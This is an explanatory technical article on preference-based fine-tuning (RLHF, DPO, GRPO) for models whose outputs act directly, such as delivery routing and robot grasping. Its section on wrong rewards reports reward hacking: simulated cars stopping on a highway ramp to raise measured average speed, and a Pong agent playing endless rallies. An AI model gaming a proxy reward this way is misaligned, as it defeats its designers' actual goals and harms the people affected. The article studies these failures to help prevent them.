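# Preference-based fine-tuning for models whose outputs are operational decisions

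## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what is an operational decision?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods that adjust an existing machine-learning model using judgements about which of its outputs are better. Outputs are compared by a person, by another model or through a measurement, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better ones. The public learned of these methods through chat assistants, and OpenAI mentioned one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when it announced ChatGPT. In chat, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Engineers now also apply these methods to models whose outputs take effect directly, for example by starting a video, moving a robot arm or ordering stock.

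Developers usually train models on judgements because nobody can write down a good measure of success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. A person who could not state a scoring rule for either may still recognise the better of two attempts.

### Two delivery routes

A dispatcher has to send a van across a city, either by the ring road or through the centre. The situation, $x$, includes the parcels on board, the hour and the traffic. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that turns a situation into an action. A trained model's policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of taking route $y$ in situation $x$. A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions, such as those from the van's whole morning. A *reward*, $r(x,y)$, is a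 number that scores route $y$ in situation $x$.

Suppose the dispatcher marks the ring road as the better of the two routes. This gives a *preference pair*, which consists of a chosen output $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected output $y_l$ (the loser). The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before preference training, for instance a model that imitates what past dispatchers did.

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects rewards to pairs:

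$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the dispatcher prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the ring road has reward 2 and the centre has reward 1, the dispatcher should pick the ring road about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that the formula is only an approximation that often works and is "not a law of nature".

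RLHF uses the formula in two stages. Engineers first fit a *reward model* $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$ that scores outputs as the source of the feedback would. They choose $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Then they train the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to score well:

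$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over situations from a dataset $D$ and over the routes that the policy picks in them. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the new policy, with natural logarithms throughout; it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and because without the penalty the policy can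 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The choice of $\beta$ can substantially change the best policy under this objective, which gives each output its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model splits evenly between the two routes and the reward model scores the ring road 0.2 higher, the best policy takes the ring road 55 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

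Rafailov and colleagues turned that known form around. If every reward implies a best policy, then every policy implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the situation. That extra term is the same for both routes, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss that trains the policy straight from the pairs, with no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

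$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\!\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs. The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more or less probable the output $y$ has become since training began.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen route and −1 for the rejected one, the margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The modelled probability of the dispatcher's choice is then $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$. The loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. If the two routes are the only options, the reference model took the chosen route 9 percent of the time and the new policy takes it 67 percent of the time, but the modelled preference is still close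 to one half. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can change a lot before the loss on a pair becomes small.

DPO needs pairs. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs scores, which may come from a reward model or from a fixed rule. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning for language models. Earlier practice trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples $G$ outputs for the same situation, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each with its group:

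$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The *advantage* $A_i$ is positive for outputs above the group's average, and "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose a planner samples four routes, and a simulator gives 1 to the only route that arrives on time and 0 to the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the on-time route has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four arrive on time, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

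In the version that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used with 16 samples per question, the policy then maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. The KL penalty is the same brake as in RLHF.

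### From control to language

Most published uses of these formulas concern text, but the method was first used to train agents that act. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of inferring a goal from comparisons to two independent papers from 2011; the name RLHF came later. Most of the field cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) as its origin. In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it, and the person continued to compare new clips throughout.

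With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as policies trained on the tasks' real reward functions. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

Starting in 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, which simplified the problem. Lambert explains that the prompts typically come from a dataset, the model writes one answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the episode ends. Much of the complexity removed by this setup returns when models take actions.

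### Operational decisions

An *operational decision* is a model output that takes effect in the world without a person first reading and approving it. A route sent straight to a van's navigation system is an operational decision, but the same route shown to a dispatcher as a suggestion is not. The definition depends on how a model is used rather than what kind of model it is, so a language model makes an operational decision when it calls a booking system without review, but not when it replies in a chat.

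A related distinction is between forecasting and choosing. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether an algorithm should learn accurate probabilities, with preferences applied afterwards, or learn directly which action to take. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of a jam on the ring road. If an unnecessary detour wastes ten minutes and a jam wastes forty, the dispatcher should detour whenever the chance of a jam exceeds $10/(10+40)$, or 20 percent. That threshold expresses the preference, and anyone can inspect or change it. Gans proves that, under certain conditions on how training responds to preferences, this separation does at least as well as building the preferences into the training, though the result can reverse when people struggle to use the probabilities. When the model's output is an operational decision, no dispatcher applies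 the threshold, so someone has to settle the trade-off between ten minutes and forty in advance, in an explicit rule or inside the policy.

Four things then differ from chat.

*Usually only one option is carried out.* A rater can read two chatbot answers to the same question in full, but the van takes only one route. Nobody finds out how long the other route would have taken at 8:40 that morning, so the judgment that the ring road was better relies on a guess, a simulation or other mornings. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem even in simulation. They did not assume that they could reset the system to any chosen state, so the two clips in a comparison generally began from different situations. Their method still worked, but a rater's preference could reflect a lucky starting position as well as good control.

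*The action changes the next situation.* A van sent to the ring road at nine is not available in the centre at ten. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this weakens the KL penalty. The penalty compares the trained policy with the reference model one choice at a time, but small differences in each choice can add up and lead to situations that the reference model hardly ever reached. In their simulation of diabetes patients, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the starting policy was close to it by that measure, but it took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The same problem arises in long conversations and when language models use tools, but not in chat where each answer stands alone.

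*Consequences can be measured, but often late.* The delivery firm can record when the van arrives, whereas the helpfulness of a chat answer is mostly a reader's opinion (except in mathematics and code, which a program can check). But the firm needs months to learn whether customers stay, and by then thousands of other decisions have also affected the result. It is tempting to train on whatever can be measured soon, such as punctuality. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the same substitution in recommender systems, where engineers who care about users' well-being fall back on clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure.

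*The people affected by a decision may not be the ones who give feedback on it.* A chat user at least reads the answer, even if paid raters supplied many of the training comparisons. A dispatcher who compares delivery routes does not drive the van, wait for the parcel or live on the street that the van uses as a short cut.

### Wrong rewards

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers, or the people affected, want. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines it more narrowly, calling a reward misspecified when the policy that an agent derives from it fails the user's expectations. That definition suits a household robot with one owner, but it would not count a reward as misspecified if the resulting delivery policy pleased the dispatcher while filling a residential street with vans.

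Pan and colleagues sort such gaps into three kinds, which also apply to the routes. In misweighting, the reward includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions, such as counting both minutes and fuel but giving fuel too little weight. In an ontological error, the reward uses a poor stand-in for a concept, such as average speed for journey time. In an error of scope, the reward measures too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways pushes congestion onto local streets.

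*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the reward was the average speed of all cars near a highway ramp. Small models learned to merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp permanently so that the many cars on the highway would not have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. The team tested nine misspecified rewards in four simulated settings. In five cases, the true reward fell as models became more capable or trained harder, and in four of those the fall was sudden. A flawed reward does not always lead to harm, but it is hard to predict from tests on a weaker model when it will.

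Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a measured reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This definition is very strict, because when all probabilistic policies count, a measured reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more usable threshold. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy, and hacking occurs when training on the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In their traffic simulation, cars trained on average speed blocked the ramps, and the true score, a penalty for total commuting time, became about 25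 times worse than under the starting policy. This threshold is a natural one for a company with a working system, because the company could have kept its old policy.

A reward model learned from people's preferences can also be exploited, because it only approximates their judgement. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it fits an implied reward to the comparison pairs, including any errors in them. DeepSeek-AI scored mathematics and code with fixed rules because learned reward models had been susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It needed preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final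 stage, because it had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

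## What does a preference label record when the output is an action?

The loss functions for reward models and for DPO work the same way no matter who or what chose the better output in a pair, or what information they had. A delivery firm could therefore get its labeled pairs of routes from a dispatcher who compares two routes on a screen, a customer survey, a driver who overrides the navigation system, or a program that checks which vans arrived on time. Engineers often call all of these labels preferences, although arrival times measure an outcome rather than what anyone prefers.

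### Six kinds of signal

A *stated preference* is a judgement that someone gives when asked, while a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from the person's behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues draw a similar line between explicit feedback, which a person gives in order to teach the system, and implicit feedback, which is a by-product of what the person was already doing. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) also consider what the person knows, how tired they are and what the interface shows them.

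| Signal | Who produces it | What it is evidence of | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a rater | A dispatcher, expert or paid rater who looks at two outputs | Which output looked better, given what the screen showed | How much better it was, why, and any effect that was off the screen |
| Survey answer | A customer, viewer or passenger, when asked | What the person will say about an experience | People who do not answer, experiences nobody asks about |
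| Behaviour | A user who clicks, watches, buys or leaves | What the person did with the options on offer | The reason (liking, habit, impulse), and options the person never saw |
| Intervention | A driver or operator who takes over from the model | That taking over seemed better than letting the model continue | What the model would have done next |
| Outcome label | A sensor or program, following a rule that someone chose | That a measured result occurred | Everything the rule does not measure, and the part that luck played |
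| Score from another model | A reward model, or a language model acting as judge | How that model rates the output | Whatever its training data or instructions lacked |

Comparisons are easier to give than ratings, and experts can supply them too. For example, staff at the Chinese retailer JD.com judge pairs of sales forecasts. But each comparison carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on comparisons can credit the wrong feature of the winning output. If the dispatcher's preferred routes all happened to start before nine, the reward model may learn to score early starts higher.

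When a person takes over from the model, which is called an *intervention*, engineers can treat the takeover as a sign that the preceding action was bad, or they can treat what the person did next as an example to copy. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets comparisons, corrections and off switches in the same way, as choices from a set of options. Someone who switches off a robot chooses between a trajectory in which the robot stands still from that moment and one in which it carries on. If standing still is worth −1 to that person and carrying on −3, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88 percent chance that they press the switch. The press is evidence that stopping looked better than continuing, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done. It also depends on the person's guess about the robot's next move, so a nervous driver who grabs the wheel from a car that was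 about to brake produces the same label as one who prevents a crash.

An *outcome label* is a mark of better or worse that a program computes from what happened. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the equivalent for language models, in which engineers build pairs automatically by ranking a correct mathematical solution above an incorrect one. This method transfers imperfectly to actions. An incorrect solution is wrong however the model reached it, but a van sent down the better road at 8:40 may still arrive late because of an accident.

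### Costs, rewards and preferences

An optimizer handles costs, rewards and preferences identically once an engineer has turned them into numbers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) object in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this merges three different things. Costs come from control engineering, where energy or fuel is a physical quantity and a best solution often exists. Rewards come from the psychology of animal learning, and reinforcement learning borrowed them as a signal to maximize. Preferences come from philosophy and economics and concern what a person would rather have.

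The main problem with treating preference labels as rewards is that preferences are unstable. Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers expect a cost or reward function to give the same action in the same situation the same number every time. People's preferences change with experience, sometimes within a single labelling session, and with how a screen presents the options. The usual justification for turning preferences into one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert's lecture concludes that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, and that engineers have inherited reinforcement learning's optimizers without its guarantees. Pooling several people's preferences in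 one reward model makes the problem worse, because someone must then decide whose preferences count.

Lambert and colleagues saw the main danger in the move from control to language, where success has no clear definition. Operational decisions bring the methods back towards control, which removes part of the objection, because litres of fuel and minutes of delay are costs in the original control-theory sense. But the problem returns in a new form if a firm trains its routing policy on a single reward that adds up fuel, punctuality and a model of the dispatcher's choices. The policy will then trade litres against the dispatcher's opinions at a fixed rate, even though those opinions might have been different at another time.

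A reward model that predicts new judgements well is still a useful summary of them, at least in situations like those it was trained on. But the fit is often loose. In the language studies that Lambert and colleagues cite, reward models agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75 percent of comparisons.

### Behaviour and the inversion problem

Behaviour is the easiest human signal to collect, and recommender systems record vast amounts of it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why it can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The host's conclusion might well have been right if the bowl had held salad.

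Their mathematical model divides a user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each item, such as a video, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. On average the reflective self enjoys $1/(1-q)$ items, and impulse then adds $p/(1-p)$ items that are worth nothing to it. Suppose that an enjoyed item is worth 2 and that the time any item takes would have been worth 1 elsewhere. The average session then has

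$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and no impulse, the user watches five items and gains 5. If the platform finds videos that raise $p$ to 0.8, sessions grow to nine items and the gain falls to 1. At $p = 0.9$, a session would average 14 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so a user who foresees this stays away. An analyst who tracks session length would see what looks like steady improvement, and then sudden departures. But longer sessions can also come with larger gains. With no impulse and $q = 8/9$, the user again watches nine items on average but gains 9, so average session length alone cannot distinguish this case from the one where the user gains 1.

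*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) calls the general difficulty an *inversion problem*, which arises when the goal concerns a mental state, such as what someone wants, but the data contain only behaviour. More data will improve predictions of behaviour, but inferring the mental state also requires a theory of how it produces that behaviour, much as a sonar operator needs the physics of sound in water to turn echoes into distances.

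The argument also applies to experts. Research that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite suggests that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A model trained to reproduce their diagnoses learns the errors caused by fatigue as well as the expertise, and the same would be true of a model trained on a dispatcher's last fifty comparisons of the day.

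An audit of Facebook provides evidence from a live system. In the United States, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors allowed for the user's interest in the content. When asked, the same users said they valued the posts of both groups about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the pattern. The proposed explanation is that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports this explanation, but the audit did not vary how fast people clicked.

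Asking people what they want also has faults. Surveys cost more than logging clicks, so they yield fewer answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) lists known distortions such as the framing of a question, the order of the options and the respondent's emotions, and notes that people may form a preference only while answering. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they favoured, and concludes that such labels resemble survey measurements more than observations of a stable preference.

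The critique of behaviour also makes a philosophical assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, which someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos could dispute. The 2023 paper concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. It proposes combining the signals by surveying a small sample, learning which behaviours go with satisfaction, and applying the result to the much larger logs. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou, for example, runs a satisfaction survey alongside its behavioural data. Partial corrections can help. Search engineers learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on the top results even when lower ones are better, and they improved their rankings by allowing for this.

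### What a comparison of two stretches measures

A rater who compares actions usually sees a stretch cut out of something longer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two accounts of what the rater then judges. According to *partial return*, which Christiano and colleagues and most of their successors assumed, people favour the stretch that collected more reward while it lasted. According to *regret*, they favour the stretch that fell less far short of the best available behaviour. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a stretch $\sigma$ is

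$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from situation $s$. The stretch begins in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, and the sum is its partial return.

Suppose a van loses one point for every block it drives until it reaches the customer. In one clip, a van starts eight blocks away and drives two blocks straight towards the customer. In the other, a van starts three blocks away, drives a block down a side street and comes back. Both lose two points. The first van's regret is $-8 - (-2 - 6) = 0$, because it wasted no blocks, and the second van's is $-3 - (-2 - 3) = 2$, the two blocks it wasted.

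A third account leads to the opposite choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return, which adds the reward within the clip to the reward the rater expects after it, without subtracting the value of the starting point. Under this measure, the rater prefers the wandering van because it finishes closer to the customer.

| Account of the rater's choice | Efficient van, bad start | Wandering van, good start | Chance that the rater picks the efficient van |
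|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return (higher is better) | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return (higher is better) | −8 | −5 | 5% |

So the same click could mean "drove well" or "is nearly there", and an engineer who assumes the wrong account will fit the wrong reward. Regret and bootstrapped return agree when both clips start in the same situation and actions have deterministic results, so there is good reason to match the starting points where possible. In ordinary chat training, the differences between the accounts largely disappear because one answer is the whole episode.

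Partial return can also predict the same preferences for rewards that have different best policies. If the reward for every block rises by two points, so that driving a block earns +1 instead of −1, the van should never arrive. The predicted preferences stay the same, however, because any two clips of equal length gain the same amount. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to regret would identify a reward with the right best policies, but that comparisons made according to partial return may not.

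The researchers tested which account describes people better with subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, in which a van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and took a small penalty for each move. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 judgements from 50 subjects remained. They scored each account's predictions with the loss used to fit reward models, where lower is better. Predicting even odds for every pair scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57.

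Regret predicted the recorded answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the recorded answer a probability of roughly 57 percent, against 54 percent for partial return. With about 180 judgements or more, rewards learned under either account produced near-optimal driving, so regret's advantage showed mainly in sets of about 90 or fewer. The subjects also knew the scoring rule and could see the whole map, which a rater of real traffic cannot do.

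The result also matters for simulation studies, because many replace human raters with a program that labels clips by partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids such labels, arguing that they do not match human judgements.

### What raters know and what they are asked

Judging by regret is hard because the rater has to know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) makes this objection and proposes an account between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge of how the environment responds. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge with the trained policy's likely ability in mind, rather than assume perfect behaviour. In their example, one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a long road inland. A rater who imagines a perfect driver prefers the cliff road, but a trained policy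 that steers slightly less well than the car in the clip may go over the edge. Their human study found that people do consider ability, and that priming them with different beliefs about the agent significantly changed their choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's preference labels could change even when everyone in an experiment had learned the same scoring rule for the game. In the first experiment, one group also saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret and a third saw neither, with about 40 people in each. The researchers didn't tell the first two groups to use the numbers, but each group's choices moved significantly towards those its number would predict. Training people to judge clips by partial return or regret had a similar effect, although the regret training did not carry over to a new game. Rewording the question also shifted the answers, but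 only for some measures and settings. Preference labels therefore depend partly on the interface and instructions, and a team that reuses old labels needs to know what the raters saw.

Any of the six signals can be tested by asking whether it would change if the person knew all the consequences of the action. If it would, more training on it will make the policy better at something the person would reject. The dispatcher who picked the ring road might choose differently if they knew it takes the van past a school at closing time. The nervous driver might have left the wheel alone if they had known the car was about to brake. For behaviour, the test has to be about what the person would choose on reflection, since the guest at the party knows what chips do and eats them anyway. An outcome label stays the same whatever anyone knows, so the test there is whether the manager who chose the measure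 would still reward punctuality after seeing how the vans achieve it.

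## How do the training methods change when the output is an action?

In chat, DPO and RLHF score one answer to one prompt. A robot arm picking up a cup carries out hundreds of movement commands, and each one changes the next camera image. A preference pair therefore usually consists of two whole attempts, or trajectories, and DPO requires the probability of each.

### DPO over trajectories

A trajectory $\tau$ passes through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Its probability depends on both the policy and the world:

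$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \times \underbrace{\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{policy}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{world}}$$

The *transition probability* $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the chance that an action leads to a particular next situation, for example that the cup stays in the gripper when the arm lifts it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real kitchen. Fortunately, DPO uses only the ratio between the new policy and the reference model. Both act in the same world, so $p(s_0)$ and all the transition terms cancel:

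$$h(\tau) = \log \frac{p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The DPO loss then keeps its usual form, with $\tau_w$ as the chosen trajectory and $\tau_l$ as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau_w,\tau_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(\tau_w) - h(\tau_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Small changes add up in this sum. If the new policy makes each of 20 actions 5 percent more probable, the whole attempt becomes 2.65 times as probable.

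*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to train robot policies on pairs of attempts that began in the same situation. Training language-model agents relies on the same cancellation. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), a transcript contains both the agent's text and the environment's replies, but the loss counts only the agent's text.

### When luck decides which attempt wins

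The cancellation is correct, but DPO also assumes that $\beta h(\tau)$ equals the trajectory's reward, apart from a term that both attempts share. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward equals when a policy acts over several steps:

$$r(\tau) = \beta h(\tau) + V(s_0) + \sum_t \Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big)$$

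Here $V(s)$ is the reward that the best policy can still expect from situation $s$, after subtracting the KL penalty. The term $V(s_0)$ cancels if both attempts start in the same situation. The final sum measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected given the actions. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) similarly splits returns into an average, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of nature's actions (luck).

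The luck term is zero when every action has only one possible result. That is true of Xiong and colleagues' mathematics agents, whose tool runs code, and of ordinary text generation, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) analysed in *From r to Q*, but not of a gripper holding a wet cup, which may slip. The trajectory loss omits the term, so training attributes the luck to the policy's actions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the loss is biased in random environments and does not lead to the best policy.

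Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a safe grasp that succeeds 90 percent of the time or a risky one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. Engineers pair one attempt of each kind and, when only one succeeds, label it as better. In 100 pairs, both grasps succeed 54 times and both fail 4 times, which leaves 42 pairs with a winner. The safe grasp wins 36 of them and the risky grasp wins the other 6, or 14 percent. Training on each of those 6 pairs makes the policy more likely to choose the worse grasp.

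With unlimited pairs, the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals the log-odds of the labels, $\ln(36/6) = \ln 6 = 1.79$. The safe grasp still ranks above the risky one despite the luck in the labels. But 1.79 is the difference between the two grasps' log-odds of success, whereas their success rates differ by 0.3. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each grasp half the time, DPO would take the safe grasp 86 percent of the time, while RLHF with a reward of 1 for success would take it 57 percent of the time. The log-odds scale also gives a lot of weight to small differences between reliable actions. Grasps that succeed 99.9 and 99 percent of the time differ by 2.31 in log-odds, more than the safe and risky grasps do.

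Luck can reverse the ranking of two actions when the gap between their results varies in size. Suppose the centre route is two minutes faster than the ring road on nine mornings out of ten and an hour slower on the tenth. Pairs labelled by arrival time favour the centre nine to one, although it takes 4.2 minutes longer on average, and collecting more pairs doesn't correct this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a similar failure in methods that train a policy to reproduce high-scoring trajectories. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles, and the methods copy gambles that happened to succeed, even with infinite data.

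One remedy is to estimate the luck and subtract it. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict $V$, but this brings back much of the complexity that DPO was meant to avoid, and they left it to later work. Another remedy is to have raters judge the decision rather than the result. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes that raters judge by regret, and shows that the policy's own log-probabilities can then replace a separately learned measure of how good each action was. A rater who recognises that a bad grasp happened to work can mark it as worse, whereas an outcome label would count it as a success.

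Knox and colleagues tested this difference on randomly generated grids with risky and safe endings, using a program to label 3,000 pairs of clips for each grid. Rewards learned from regret labels led to near-optimal behaviour throughout. With partial-return labels, learning failed on all ten grids under one reward setting.

### Policies that do not give probabilities

The trajectory loss uses $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which some robot models compute directly. OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, divides each dimension of movement into 256 intervals. It predicts one interval at a time, much as a language model predicts words, so engineers can add up the log-probabilities to get $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

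Other models produce continuous movements. The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates a short series of movements, called a *chunk*, by *flow matching*. It starts with random noise and moves it towards a usable chunk in about ten steps, following directions it learned in training. Diffusion policies also start with noise and remove it gradually. Sampling a chunk this way is easy, but calculating its probability requires tracking how the process stretches and squeezes the space of possible movements, which takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

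Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, replaces the missing probability with a prediction error. Let $x_1$ be a recorded chunk, $x_0$ random noise, and $x_u = (1-u)x_0 + u x_1$ a mixture of the two. Flow matching trains the model's prediction $v_\theta$ to match the direction from noise to chunk, $x_1 - x_0$. Liu measures the squared error at four values of $u$ between 0 and 1 and uses its negative average as a stand-in for the log-probability:

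$$\log \tilde{p}_\theta(x_1 \mid s) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{u} \big\| v_\theta(x_u, u, s) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

A model that accurately predicts the path to a chunk should also be likely to produce that chunk. If training lowers the error on the chosen chunk from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises it on the rejected one from 0.5 to 0.6, the log-ratios are +0.1 and −0.1, and DPO proceeds as before.

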